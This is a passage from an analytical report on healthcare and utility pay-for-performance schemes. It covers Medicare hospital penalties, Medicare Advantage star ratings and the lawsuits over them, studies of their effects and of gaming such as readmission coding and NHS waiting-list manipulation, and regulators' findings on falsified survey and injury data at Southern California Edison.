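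Grouping also has drawbacks. If hospitals in poor areas give worse care, comparing them with their group's median makes that care look normal. A small change in patient mix can also move a hospital near the edge of a group into another group with a different median.

A hospital avoids a penalty only if it does no worse than the median on every condition. If the six results were independent, fewer than 2% of hospitals would do so. The true share is higher, because good hospitals tend to do well on several conditions and small hospitals have too few cases to be scored on some. Adding conditions still exposes more hospitals to penalties. CMS will add sepsis from fiscal year 2030, after sending hospitals two years of confidential reports that show how the addition would change their penalties.

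### The worst-scoring quarter

The Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program covers harm that patients suffer in the hospital, such as infections and surgical complications. CMS combines measures of this harm into a composite score for each hospital and cuts Medicare's payments to the worst-scoring 25% by 1%.

Because the share of hospitals penalized is fixed, a quarter would still pay if every hospital halved its infections, and three-quarters would still pay nothing if care got worse everywhere. The fixed share is practical for CMS, which never has to guess what rate of harm is achievable and always knows roughly how much it will save. But a patient can learn from the penalty only that other hospitals scored better, perhaps by very little.

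A hospital with payments of $100 million loses $1 million if it falls just inside the worst quarter and nothing if it falls just outside. A small improvement doesn't change the penalty for a hospital far from the cutoff. The same infections also count in the safety part of Value-Based Purchasing, where one more point on a measure is worth about $28,000 to the hospital in the earlier example. So a slightly lower infection rate can bring that hospital $28,000 or more than $1 million, depending on where other hospitals finish.

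### Star ratings for private insurers

More than half of Medicare's beneficiaries now belong to Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers a sum for each member and the insurers pay for that member's care. CMS rates each insurer's contract, which may cover many plans, from one to five stars. The rating is a composite of up to 43 measures, including medical results, members' opinions and customer service, according to MundoNow's *Medicare Releases 2027 Star Ratings for Plans* (2026).

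CMS converts each result into one to five stars using cut-off points, takes a weighted average of the stars, and rounds it to the nearest half, so an average of 3.75 becomes four stars. A contract with four stars or more receives a bonus, which in most counties raises the ceiling on Medicare's payment per member by five percentage points. Contracts that miss the bonus do not fund it, so high ratings cost the government more.

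A small drop on one measure can carry through all of these steps. Suppose the weights add up to 80 and a contract has an average of 3.76. If it just misses a cut-off and loses one star on a measure with a weight of 3, its average drops to 3.72, its rating drops from four stars to 3.5, and it loses the whole bonus. In the ratings CMS published in October 2026, which decide payments in 2028, the largest contract of the insurer Alignment Healthcare, with about 81% of its members, fell from four stars to 3.5. The company's shares fell 23% in after-hours trading, according to Asianet Newsable's *HUM Stock Soars, ALHC Sinks As CMS Star Ratings Redraw 2028 Bonuses*.

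The cut-offs depend on other insurers' results. For most measures, a clustering program sets the four cut-offs from the current year's results so that contracts are as similar as possible within each star group and as different as possible between groups. If every contract did worse, the cut-offs would probably fall, as Wakely's *2025 Star Rating Cut Point Changes* (2024) points out. Insurers see draft cut-offs only in September, long after members received the care. In September 2026, about half of the draft cut-offs were harder to reach than before, a third were unchanged and 17% were easier, according to Healthcare Dive.

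CMS has added two protections against erratic cut-offs, both in the regulation on FindLaw. Since October 2022, a cut-off can move by at most 5 percentage points a year on measures that run from 0 to 100. Since October 2023, CMS has removed extreme results before clustering. Without that step, a few very poor contracts can form a one-star group and push mediocre contracts into higher groups, much as firm A's collapse reduced firm B's penalty in the five-firm example. Removing extreme results makes the ratings fairer but raises the cut-offs for everyone else.

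### Merging contracts to lift a rating

Until Congress changed the law in 2018, an insurer could raise its ratings without improving anything. It could merge a low-rated contract into a high-rated one, and all the members would then count under the higher rating. If it merged a contract with 100,000 members and 3.5 stars into one with 50,000 members and 4.5 stars, it collected bonuses on all 150,000. The insurer gamed the ratings without misreporting, since every figure it gave CMS was true.

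For mergers from 2019 onwards, CMS must average the contracts' results, weighted by membership. In the example, the average is 3.83, which rounds to four stars. The rule stops an insurer from giving a weak contract the strong one's full rating, but a merger can still raise the weak contract to four stars if the strong one scores high enough. CMS has defended the rule in court. In June 2026 an appeals court upheld a Louisiana insurer's rating that included data from a contract the insurer had merged into another, as Rothauser (2026) reported in *DC Circ. Backs CMS In Medicare Advantage Rating Fight*.

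Ratings kept rising after the fix, so merging can't be the whole explanation. Teno and Ankuda (2022), in *The Lake Wobegon Effect*, noted that nearly all members were by then in plans that CMS rated above average, compared with 28% in 2012. Temporary pandemic rules, which let most contracts keep the better of two years' results, had inflated the 2022 ratings. The 2027 ratings give four stars or more to 37% of contracts, which have about 71% of the members. That gap would appear if large contracts were better run, or if insurers were still moving members into the contracts that earn bonuses.

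### Cut-offs in court

So much money depends on the cut-offs that insurers now challenge them regularly. SCAN, a health plan that fell from 4.5 stars to 3.5 in the 2024 ratings, sued over how CMS had combined its two protections. CMS had recalculated the previous year's cut-offs as if it had already removed the extreme results, then measured the 5-point limit from those figures instead of the published ones. If the published cut-off was 70, the recalculated one was 78, and the new data produced one of 84, CMS's method would allow a cut-off of 83 and SCAN's only 75. In June 2024 a federal judge agreed with SCAN, whose chief executive put the lost bonuses at $250 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Judge sides with SCAN Health Plan in dispute with CMS*.

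Humana has had less success in court. The share of its members in contracts with four stars or more fell from 94% to 25% in October 2024. It complained that several cut-offs had moved "abruptly and substantially upward" and that CMS had withheld the data it needed to check them. A judge in Texas dismissed the case in July 2025 because Humana had sued before finishing its appeal to CMS, according to Home Health Care News' *Judge Dismisses Humana's Medicare Advantage Star Ratings Lawsuit Against CMS* (2025). Humana lost again that October. An appeals court heard its case on December 4, 2026, as Brewer (2026) reported in *5th Circ. Weighs If Humana Medicare Star Ratings Invalid*. By then its largest contract had returned to four stars.

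In May 2026, a judge in Georgia ordered CMS to leave 20 measures out of its rating of the insurer Clover Health. Ten drew on data that the law did not allow CMS to use, and CMS had adopted the other ten without the public consultation that the law requires, according to National Law Review's *Clover Health Decision Raises Significant Questions for CMS Star Ratings Framework*. Clover's main contract rose from 3.5 stars to 4.5, with about $120 million in bonuses at stake. CMS has appealed. CVS Health and UnitedHealth have since filed their own suits, and CVS puts its loss at more than $2 billion, as Clough (2026) reported in *CVS Says Faulty Medicare Advantage Ratings Will Cost It $2B*.

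The order applies only to Clover, so CMS now scores Clover on a different composite from its rivals. Clover received five stars for 2027 without the 20 measures and says it would have received 4.5 with them. If each insurer can sue to remove the measures on which it did badly, insurers' ratings will no longer be comparable. Hospitals can't bring such cases, because the law bars courts from reviewing the methods of all three hospital schemes. This keeps the comparison between hospitals uniform, but it would also stop courts from correcting a mistake like the one SCAN found.

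### How far ranks move

All four schemes assume that a difference in scores reflects a difference in performance. Jacobs, Goddard and Smith (2005), in *How robust are hospital ranks based on composite performance measures?*, tested that assumption with data on 117 English hospitals. They built a composite and simulated how it would vary with chance, different weights and different ways of adding up the measures. Subtle changes moved some hospitals almost half the length of the league table.

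Most of the American evidence concerns CMS's star ratings for hospitals, which are separate from the insurers' ratings and have no payments attached, though they use many of the same measures as the payment schemes. *The problem with composite indicators* (Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos, 2018) cites simulations in which about 30% of hospitals would change their rating from one year to the next by chance alone. It also finds that the choice of measures can favour some kinds of hospital. Specialty hospitals, for example, report fewer measures, and 87% of them received four or five stars in 2015, compared with 28% of all hospitals.

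Other researchers have changed one step of CMS's method at a time. *Calculation of Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings*, a 2024 study of 3,076 hospitals, removed the step that groups hospitals by how many kinds of measure they report, which changed the ratings of 19% of hospitals. *Concordance of Hospital Ranks and Category Ratings* (2022) replaced CMS's weights with equal ones. Hospitals moved by 2.6 percentiles on average, but 24% received a different number of stars. If the four boundaries between star ratings had stayed fixed, a shift that small would have changed the ratings of only about a tenth of hospitals, so the boundaries probably moved when the researchers reran the clustering. Large changes in rating were rare, so a difference of several stars is more trustworthy than a difference of one.

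That result may help explain why studies disagree about how much the scoring method affects rankings. *Composite measures of quality of health care*, a 2022 literature review, found that some researchers report very different rankings when the method changes, while others report highly correlated ones. Both can be true of the same hospitals, because two rankings can correlate highly across the whole list even if some hospitals move a few places. Where payment changes sharply at a cutoff, a move of a few places near it can change what a hospital receives.

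Chance affects a hospital's score more when few infections are predicted. CMS scores a hospital on a type of infection if at least one case is predicted from its patients' risks. A hospital with exactly average care and exactly one predicted MRSA infection has a 37% chance of having none, which earns all 10 points. If it has one infection, its ratio of actual to predicted infections is 1.0, well above the threshold of 0.65, and it earns no achievement points.

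Combining measures can reduce noise, and Austin, Ceyisakar and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking hospital performance based on individual indicators*, used simulations to study when it does. The gain depends on whether the measures reflect the same underlying quality. Suppose real differences between hospitals make up 40% of the variance in each of ten measures, with luck making up the rest. If good hospitals are good at everything, real differences make up 87% of the variance in the average of the ten. If performance on one measure is unrelated to performance on another, the share stays at 40%. A composite that covers very different kinds of care may therefore be little more reliable than its parts.

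The cost of such errors depends on the payment rule. If luck takes 3 points off a hospital's score under Value-Based Purchasing when the average is 30, the hospital loses 0.2% of its base payments. Under the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program, the same hospital loses nothing if it is far from the cut-off for the worst-scoring quarter of hospitals, but loses the full 1% if bad luck pushes it across. Insurers face the same risk at four stars. *Fluctuating Star Ratings and Medicare Advantage Bonuses* (2025) followed 552 contracts for an average of eight years and found that each crossed the four-star line 1.6 times on average. Some of those crossings must reflect real changes in quality, but contracts can also cross when CMS moves a cut-off.

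## Natural experiments on results and gaming

A rise in performance after a payment scheme starts is weak evidence that the scheme worked. Luck or a new scoring method can raise a hospital's score, and US readmission rates were already falling slowly before Medicare began penalising hospitals for high rates. Researchers get better evidence by comparing the change in hospitals or countries in the scheme with the change in those left out. Economists call this a natural experiment if a government, not a researcher, decided who was in the scheme, and the calculation is called difference-in-differences. If deaths fall from 12% to 11% of patients in hospitals with the scheme and from 12% to 11.4% in the others, the estimated effect is a fall of 0.4 percentage points. The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed equally without the scheme, and most disputes about these studies concern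 that assumption.

### The Premier demonstration

Medicare first tried paying hospitals for performance with volunteers, in the Premier Hospital Quality Incentive Demonstration. Hospitals with the best results or the most improvement received bonuses, worth 2% of Medicare payments for the top tenth and 1% for the next tenth (Irshad, Janko and Koshy, 2013, *Testing the Incentive Power of Pay for Performance*).

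Lindenauer and colleagues evaluated the first two years by comparing 207 of the volunteers with 406 hospitals that published the same quality measures but couldn't earn a bonus. After adjusting for the hospitals' starting performance, they found that the bonuses were associated with an extra improvement of 2.6% to 4.1% in how often patients received the recommended care, depending on the condition. The worst fifth of the paid hospitals improved by 16.1% and the best fifth by only 1.9%, although a prize for the top tenth should mostly motivate hospitals that are close to winning it. The rewards for improvement may explain some of that gap, but weak hospitals also had more room to improve, and some had just had an unlucky first year.

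Better adherence to recommended care did not lead to fewer deaths. Jha and colleagues compared 252 Premier hospitals with 3,363 others, using the records of more than 6 million patients between 2003 and 2009. At the start, about 12% of patients with the four conditions studied died within 30 days. That rate fell by about 0.04 percentage points a quarter in both groups, or about one point over six years. Irshad and colleagues report no significant difference for the conditions combined or for any one of them. At the end, the death rate after heart bypass surgery was 4.12% in Premier hospitals and 3.34% in the others.

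The main weakness of both studies is that the Premier hospitals had chosen to join. About 90% of them were private non-profits, compared with 61% of the others. The comparison hospitals also published their results, so the studies measured the effect of money on top of any effect publicity may have had. Arnold Epstein, who worked on the mortality study, blamed the design of the scheme, saying in a Harvard School of Public Health release that the incentives were small and that patient outcomes were not the main focus.

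Igna Bonfrer and colleagues studied 1,189 hospitals, 214 of which had adopted performance pay early. After more than a decade, the early adopters had no better process scores and no lower mortality than the rest, according to The Hospitalist.

### Value-Based Purchasing

Hospital Value-Based Purchasing, which pays hospitals by composite score, covered most general hospitals from its start in fiscal year 2013, so researchers had few others to compare them with. Figueroa, Tsugawa and colleagues (2016), in *Association between the Value-Based Purchasing pay for performance program and patient mortality*, compared 2,919 participants with 1,348 hospitals outside the scheme. Deaths from heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia fell by 0.03 percentage points a quarter more in the participating hospitals, a difference too small to distinguish from no effect. The published 95% interval, the range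 of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from −0.08 to 0.13. It should be centred on the estimate of −0.03, so one of the figures is probably a misprint.

Andrew Ryan and colleagues followed the scheme for four years, comparing participating hospitals with critical access hospitals, small rural hospitals that Medicare pays under different rules. They matched hospitals on earlier performance. Participating hospitals did not do significantly better on recommended care (0.08 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.30) or on patients' experience (−0.09, from −0.31 to 0.12). Of the three death rates they studied, only the one for pneumonia fell significantly more than in the comparison group.

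Long, Poyer and colleagues (2017), in a letter titled *Hospital Quality and Hospital Value-Based Purchasing*, objected to using critical access hospitals as the comparison group. These hospitals have at most about 25 beds and don't have to report their results, so those that do may be unusual. For one of the outcomes, the matched comparison group had only 31 hospitals.

Banerjee, McCormick and colleagues (2019), in *Association between degree of exposure to the Hospital Value Based Purchasing Program*, avoided the problem by comparing participating hospitals with each other. They split 1,902 hospitals into 540 where Medicare patients accounted for an average of 61% of patient days and 1,362 where they accounted for 41%. If the money changes behaviour, hospitals that depend more on Medicare should improve more. The table shows the estimated effects on deaths within 30 days, in percentage points,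 with 95% intervals.

| Condition | Participants compared with small rural hospitals | Hospitals that depend more on Medicare compared with those that depend less |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | −0.28 (−1.72 to 1.15) | 0.03 (−0.13 to 0.19) |
| Heart failure | −0.21 (−0.53 to 0.11) | 0.04 (−0.08 to 0.16) |
| Pneumonia | −0.43 (−0.71 to −0.15) | 0.11 (−0.04 to 0.27) |

About 16% of heart attack patients died within 30 days, so the first interval in the table runs from a fall in mortality of about a tenth to a rise of 7%. The intervals in the last column are much narrower, but they come from comparing two groups of hospitals that were both in the scheme and differed in exposure by only 20 points.

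The two designs can still be checked against each other. If the scheme cut pneumonia deaths by 0.43 points at a hospital of average exposure (46%), and the effect grows in proportion to exposure, the more dependent hospitals should have improved by about 0.19 points more than the others. That difference lies outside the interval in the last column, so the pneumonia result is probably due in part to the small rural hospitals in the comparison group.

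Norton, Lawton and Li (2020), in *Moneyball in Medicare*, did find that hospitals respond to the money. Using data from 2015 to 2018, they calculated what each of about 2,700 hospitals would gain by moving up a tenth of the distribution on one measure, either survival after one of three conditions or Medicare spending per patient. Hospitals improved more the next year on measures where they had more to gain, and even a small incentive made a clear difference compared with none. Payment rises linearly with the composite score, but a hospital that already has full points on a measure gains nothing from improving it further. Norton and colleagues recommend giving nearly every hospital some incentive to improve on each measure, which the scheme doesn't do.

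Luck could account for part of this pattern. A hospital with full points on a measure is more likely than others to have had a lucky year, so its result will tend to fall the next year whatever the payment rule. Because these hospitals also have no incentive, the fall would look as if they had stopped trying.

Any response to the incentives was too small to show up in national trends. GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that most bonuses and penalties were below 0.5% of payments and that most quality trends had not noticeably changed. Hospital officials told GAO that the scheme had reinforced work already under way but had not led to major changes. *Combined impact of Medicare's hospital pay for performance programs* examined Medicare's three hospital schemes together, using hospital records from 14 states between 2007 and 2016, and found no consistent improvement. That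 study mostly compared different periods, so it can't separate the effects of the schemes from those of other changes in those years.

### Readmissions and longer claim forms

Hospital readmission rates fell faster after Congress created the readmissions penalty in 2010, and they fell most for the conditions and hospitals it covered. But the official rate is adjusted for risk, so it depends on the diagnoses hospitals record as well as on how many patients return.

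Suppose 20 of a hospital's 100 patients return within 30 days, and a model predicts 20 readmissions based on their recorded illnesses. The ratio of actual to predicted readmissions is 1. If the hospital records more illnesses for the same patients, the model may predict 22, and the ratio falls to 0.91 although the same 20 patients came back.

Andrew Ibrahim and colleagues studied 6.3 million admissions between 2008 and 2014, at 3,259 hospitals subject to the penalty and 1,115 that were not. The number of secondary diagnoses recorded rose by 39% at hospitals subject to the penalty and 20% at the others. Coding could explain 63% of the fall in readmissions, according to the University of Michigan's *Hospital readmission reduction*. Ryan, who also worked on this study, noted that hospitals might have recorded too few illnesses before the penalty rather than too many afterwards.

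Ody, Msall and colleagues, in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, found a more mundane cause, a change in the electronic claim form. Until the end of 2010, the form had room for nine or ten diagnoses. A new version, which most hospitals adopted in January 2011, had room for 25. In November 2010, 81% of admissions listed nine or ten diagnoses. Two months later, 15% did, and 70% listed eleven or more.

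Ody and colleagues recalculated readmission rates using only the first nine diagnoses on each claim. Between April 2010 and September 2012, after the penalty was announced but before hospitals had to pay it, the original rates had seemed to fall 1.04 percentage points a year faster than before. The recalculated rates fell 0.54 points a year faster, which is 48% less. Over the 30 months, that was still an extra fall of 1.35 points, from a rate of about 20.5%.

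They then compared the remaining fall with two groups outside the penalty. Small rural hospitals improved almost as much on the same conditions, with a difference of 0.07 points a year (an interval from a 0.41-point fall to a 0.26-point rise). At hospitals subject to the penalty, other conditions improved by 0.22 points a year less (0.07 to 0.36). But the conditions covered by the penalty started with higher readmission rates, so the same proportional fall was larger for them in percentage points. For example, falls from 20% to 18% and from 10% to 9% are both reductions of a tenth, but the first is twice as large in percentage points. Measured in percentages, the difference between covered and other conditions was 0.5% a year, with an interval from a 1.3% fall to a 0.4% rise.

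Ody and colleagues think the penalty either did nothing or reduced readmissions throughout the system by about half as much as earlier studies had estimated. They can't tell which from their data, because the comparison groups may have learned from the hospitals and wards that were trying to avoid penalties.

The change of form shows how much improvement can come from recorded data alone, though it was not gaming. *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity* found that the extra diagnoses improved predictions of readmission by only about 1%, so they added little information about patients. The same study linked government payments for electronic records to a modest further rise in recorded illness, concentrated in the diagnoses that affect the readmissions penalty. That pattern is closer to what we would expect if some hospitals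 were coding with the penalty in mind.

Because the penalty depends on the median, no hospital would have escaped it through an increase in recorded illness that was equal everywhere. But recorded illness rose most at larger hospitals, which would have shifted penalties towards smaller ones.

### Hospitals with more to lose from readmissions

*Regression to the Mean in the Medicare Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (2019), a commentary in a medical journal, reviewed the evidence that readmissions fell most where the penalty was strongest. Hospitals that have had unusually many readmissions for a time are the most likely to pay the penalty, and their results tend to improve afterwards whether or not they try harder. After allowing for this and similar problems, the commentary found only one study that still supported the penalty.

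*Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (Gupta, 2021) isolates the effect of the readmission penalty by comparing hospitals that expected to pay different amounts. Poorer patients return to hospital more often, so hospitals that served them expected to pay more even if they gave the same care as others. Gupta concluded that hospitals' responses to the penalty explain two-thirds of the fall in readmissions, as well as a fall in deaths from heart attacks. An earlier version of the paper estimated a 5% fall in readmissions and a 3% fall in deaths within 30 days. The method works only if nothing else made hospitals with poorer patients improve faster after 2010.

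Better care accounts for about half of the effect in Gupta's estimate. The earlier version names changes in admitting behaviour as the other mechanism, meaning that hospitals became more reluctant to admit some returning patients. Hospitals can instead treat these patients in the emergency department or keep them under observation, and neither counts as a readmission. This is gaming if the patient needed a bed, but otherwise it saves money and does no harm.

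*Association between Medicare's Hospital Readmission Reduction Program and readmission rates across hospitals* took the same approach as Banerjee and colleagues and found that readmissions fell about equally at hospitals with high, moderate and low shares of Medicare patients. That result doesn't refute Gupta's, because the share of Medicare patients measures only how much revenue is exposed to a penalty, and a hospital with a high share but few readmissions has no penalty to avoid.

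### The dispute over deaths

Patients could die if hospitals are reluctant to readmit them. MedPAC (2018), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, noted that readmission penalties are large relative to those for mortality. The multitask model predicts that such an imbalance will cause problems, because it draws effort towards the measure with more money at stake.

One study that MedPAC reviewed found that deaths among heart failure patients in the 30 days after discharge rose slightly nationwide between 2010 and 2014. *Hospital value-based payment programs and disparity in the United States*, a review of research on these schemes, lists another study, based on 124,287 records of heart failure patients, in which readmissions fell and mortality rose significantly after the penalties took effect.

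The timing of the rise in deaths after discharge suggests that the penalty did not cause it. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* followed Medicare patients from 2006 to 2014. Deaths after discharge rose for heart failure and pneumonia, but they were already rising before the announcement, and the trend did not change at the announcement or when the penalties began. Deaths in hospital fell for both conditions over the same years, so part of the rise may come from very ill patients who would earlier have died in hospital but instead lived long enough to go home. MedPAC added that heart failure patients may have become sicker in ways that the risk adjustment missed.

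The evidence is weak both that the penalty caused deaths and that it saved many lives. The fall in heart attack deaths comes from a single study with one source of variation. The other studies mostly looked for a change in a trend, an approach that can miss a small effect.

### Penalties for the worst quarter

There is little evidence that the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program, which cuts payments to the worst-scoring quarter of hospitals, has improved care. Vsevolozhskaya, Manz and colleagues (2021) note in *Measurement matters* that early evaluations reported fewer infections and complications, but more recent ones have found no clear link between being penalized and the quality of care. They suggest that frequent changes to the scoring method may obscure the link.

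*Evaluation of hospital-acquired conditions reduction program in surgical procedures* (Gai, 2025) compared infections after colon surgery and abdominal hysterectomy, which count towards the penalty, with infections after other operations and found no significant difference. The data stop in September 2015, only a year after the penalties began, and infections after two kinds of operation are a small part of the harm the scheme covers. A study of 618 hospitals, listed in the same review of payment schemes, looked at four kinds of infection and reached the same conclusion about this penalty and Value-Based Purchasing together.

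The penalty may also fall on the wrong hospitals. Serpa, Gemeinhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching and Safety-Net Hospital Penalization in the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program*, found that among 3,117 hospitals, major teaching hospitals that serve many poor patients were twice as likely to be penalized as hospitals that neither teach nor serve many poor patients. The penalized hospitals may give worse care, treat sicker patients or look harder for infections, and a payment based on rank does not distinguish between these reasons.

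### Waiting times in England

England's National Health Service (NHS) went further than Medicare. From 2000 the government set a target for the maximum wait for planned surgery and lowered it every year, from 18 months in March 2001 to six months by December 2005. It also published each hospital's results. Managers of poor performers could lose their jobs, while managers of good performers received more freedom and could keep some of their hospitals' surpluses. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood called the regime "targets and terror" and likened it to the targets for managers of state enterprises in Soviet Russia.

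Scotland shared England's health policy until 1999, then chose not to follow England's change in policy. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) uses Scotland as a comparison group for 1997 to 2004. Relative to Scottish waits, English waits fell by 13 days on average, give or take about 5, and by 55 days at the 90th percentile, give or take about 22.

In their estimates, waits at that same point fell by about 21 days in England and rose by about 34 in Scotland, so most of the estimated effect rests on the assumption that English waits would have lengthened as Scottish ones did. Waits in Wales and Northern Ireland followed a similar path to Scotland's, which supports that assumption. Besley, Bevan and Burchardi (2009), in *Naming & Shaming*, compared England with Wales, where the main difference after 2001 was what happened to hospitals that missed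 their targets. An earlier version of that work also found that the English regime reduced waits.

Propper and colleagues looked for the side effects that theory predicts. Compared with Scotland, English hospitals admitted 11% more patients for planned surgery, and they did not discharge them sooner or admit fewer emergencies. Fewer patients died within 30 days of admission, and deaths after heart attacks fell by 2.1 percentage points more than in Scotland, from an average of about 16%. But heart attack patients don't wait on a list, and within England, deaths did not fall more at hospitals further from their targets, so something else, such as extra government money, probably improved English hospitals in those years. It may have shortened waits too, although the results for waits held after the researchers allowed for spending.

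The researchers did find that hospitals manipulated their lists. Patients did not count towards the target if the hospital had removed them from the list or suspended them as unfit or unavailable for surgery. For each hospital, the researchers calculated the share of waiting patients who would breach the target unless treated that quarter. When this share rose by one percentage point, an average hospital admitted about 40 more patients in the quarter, but it also excluded 22 more from the count without treating them, removing 14 from the list and suspending 8.

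Some of those 22 had died, moved to another hospital or were too ill for surgery, so the number is an upper limit on gaming of this kind. A 2006 court case, Henry v BBC, included cruder allegations that senior managers had moved patients close to the 18-month limit onto the deferred list and had put long-waiting routine cases ahead of more urgent ones. Propper and colleagues found no sign of the second practice in national data, but their measures of urgency were rough and they had no information on what happened to patients removed from a list.

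Waits did not bunch just below the limit, although theory predicts that they would. The limit fell every year, so a patient who had waited just under 12 months in March would be over the new limit in April. Because the reductions were announced in advance, hospitals gained little by keeping waits just under the current limit.

A later target had a sharp cutoff and still helped patients. From 2004, English emergency departments had to treat patients and either admit or discharge them within four hours. A study quoted in Club Troppo's *When big brother knows best* (2018) used the pile-up of patients just before the limit to estimate how long they would otherwise have waited. The target cut waits for the affected patients by 19 minutes. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them, at a cost to the NHS, and deaths fell by 14%. The researchers think the shorter waits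 saved the lives, but they describe the evidence for that as only strongly suggestive. The estimate also depends on how well they reconstructed the waits without the limit.

### Money, rankings and gaming

The largest effects come from the scheme with the largest personal stakes. Managers who could be dismissed over waiting lists had far more reason to act than a hospital that could lose half a per cent of its payments. But waiting times are also easier to change than death rates, since managers can add operating sessions within weeks. The English studies can't separate the effect of the larger threat from that of the easier task, and nobody has tested a threat of dismissal for high mortality.

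Within Medicare, the results depend on how researchers measure the incentive. Studies that measure the revenue at risk find no response, whereas Norton and colleagues and Gupta, who estimate what a hospital would gain or save by improving, find one. Economic theory predicts this difference because effort depends on the value of the next improvement. A regulator would therefore get more from a payment that rises with performance for every firm than from a large maximum payment that few firms can influence.

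The studies provide less evidence on ranking than their number suggests. None of the schemes changed the benchmark while keeping the money the same, so they can't show whether paying by comparison works better than an absolute target. The two schemes that paid by rank alone, for Premier's top fifth and Medicare's worst quarter, had little effect, as the theory of cliffs predicts. England's absolute targets had a large effect, but they came with dismissals and extra money. Absolute targets can also be too easy. When the NHS began paying family doctors for meeting 146 quality indicators in 2004, they collected nearly 97% of the available points, and their new contract cost £1.76 billion more than planned, according to Irshad and colleagues.

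The studies clash with theory most clearly over neglected tasks. Strong incentives on waiting times should have drawn effort away from other tasks, but Propper and colleagues found no evidence that they did. They suggest this was because staff already agreed that waits were too long, and hospitals had years of notice and the money to reorganise. The multitask model allows for such a result if the same reorganisation makes several tasks easier. Neglect may also have occurred in care that doesn't show up in mortality figures, such as time spent explaining a treatment.

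Gaming is also hard to find with these methods because hospitals themselves supply the diagnoses and waiting times, which are easier to falsify than death records. If an English manager falsified a patient's waiting-list date to shorten the recorded wait, it would appear as a real improvement in the comparison with Scotland.

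## Enforcement records of falsified performance data

Unlike researchers who compare groups of hospitals, a regulator that suspects misreporting can read a firm's emails and question its staff. Its decisions then describe how employees produced false figures, for how long, and what the firm had to repay. The most detailed decisions concern an electricity company in California and a water company in England.

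### Customer surveys at Southern California Edison

Southern California Edison supplies electricity to about 13 million people. From 1997 to 2003 it could earn or lose up to $10 million a year on customer satisfaction, under a scheme run by its regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). An independent company, Maritz Research, phoned a sample of customers, who rated Edison from 1 to 5, or 5+ if it had delighted them. The score was the percentage of ratings of 5 or 5+, averaged over four parts of the business. Edison had an absolute target of 64%, which rose to 69% in 2002. Scores within three points of the target brought no reward or penalty, and each point beyond that range earned or cost Edison $2 million.

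The CPUC's *Decision Regarding Performance Based Ratemaking (PBR), Finding Violations of PBR Standards* (2008) explains how staff got around the independent survey. Edison's planners, who design new connections, entered a contact number in each job record, and Edison supplied these numbers for the survey. Maritz's software discarded any number it couldn't use. When planners expected a bad rating, they left the number blank, scrambled the digits or entered a toll-free number. Some gave the number of a relative, a colleague or a customer they could rely on to give a 5+. One supervisor recalled a manager telling planners, "If the customers don't like us, they won't be getting phone calls." Edison said that no manager had known of the falsification, but the CPUC said there was overwhelming evidence that managers had known.

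Planners also lobbied customers, which Edison called "selling the survey". They handed out pens, mugs and golf balls with 5+ slogans, and some told customers that anything below a 5 was a failing score. A customer could hear this up to eight times during one project. Meter readers pressed a button after a conversation to make the customer eligible for the survey, so they could leave out an angry customer by not pressing it.

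An anonymous letter reached a senior vice-president at Edison in March 2003. Edison's auditors investigated and concluded that any problems were inadvertent. A second letter in November accused managers as well, and Edison hired outside lawyers, who interviewed hundreds of employees. Edison reported the matter to the CPUC in March 2004. Its own investigation found that at least 36 people had deliberately altered data or taken part in other misconduct, and the CPUC concluded that the practice was pervasive in most, if not all, of the district offices.

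The two sides disagreed about how much the falsification had raised the score. Edison argued that a planner would have to alter about 62 records to affect one survey, because in 2002 Maritz completed surveys for only 1,357 of the 83,791 job records it received. That argument is weak, because a random sample has, on average, the same proportions as the list it comes from. Suppose 300 of 1,000 customers are unhappy and planners remove 100 of them. The expected score rises from 70% to 78%, however few customers Maritz calls. Averaged with the scores for the other three parts of the business, that increase adds nearly two points to the overall score, worth about $3.9 million.

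Edison had better evidence in its later scores, which did not fall noticeably in 2004 and 2005, after the practices had stopped. The CPUC relied instead on staff turnover. About half the planners retired in 1996, and their replacements were inexperienced and had more work, yet scores from 1998 to 2000 were well above those of 1994 and 1995. This suggests that falsification raised the scores, but the CPUC had no separate measure of the quality of the new planners' service. The record proves that staff falsified data over seven years, but it doesn't show how many points this added to the scores.

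The CPUC decided that Edison should not benefit from having made its true performance impossible to reconstruct. It took back all $28 million of the customer satisfaction rewards and refused another $20 million that Edison had claimed. These amounts included rewards for the call centres, where the investigation had not established that any contact data were falsified.

### Injury reports at Edison

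The same scheme rewarded Edison for having few injuries, including cases that needed only first aid. Edison never set up a system to collect all the first-aid cases. It reported 72 for the whole company in 2002, but one site's records contained another 185. Edison also left out more serious injuries. An internal audit found more than 100 missing from its 1998 log, which turned a rise of at least 4% into a reported fall of 8%.

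Some supervisors discouraged employees from reporting injuries. Injured employees treated themselves, went to their own doctors or recorded their absence as sick leave or holiday. Edison concluded that its internal safety bonuses had contributed to the underreporting, especially those paid to whole teams, because an employee who reported a sprain could cost colleagues money.

The reported totals were a reason for suspicion. First-aid cases fell from 511 in 1997 to 72 in 2002, and in every year they were fewer than serious injuries, which fell from 702 to 299. By a rule of thumb that CPUC staff cited, there are about ten minor injuries for each serious one, which would have meant roughly 3,000 first-aid cases in 2002. The CPUC said Edison should have noticed the discrepancy. But the CPUC had the same figures in Edison's annual filings, paid rewards on them for four years, and left the scheme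 unchanged in its 1999 review.

It is hard to tell how much of the under-reporting came from poor records and how much from suppressed reports, because Edison had also missed first-aid cases in the years from which the CPUC calculated the first target. CPUC staff wanted the maximum penalty for every year. The commissioners thought it too speculative to infer the true figures, so they took back the $20 million of safety rewards and refused a further $15 million. The CPUC had also twice tightened the target using Edison's recent reports, from 13.0 injuries per 200,000 hours worked to 8.6, so each year of under-reporting made later targets harder to meet honestly.

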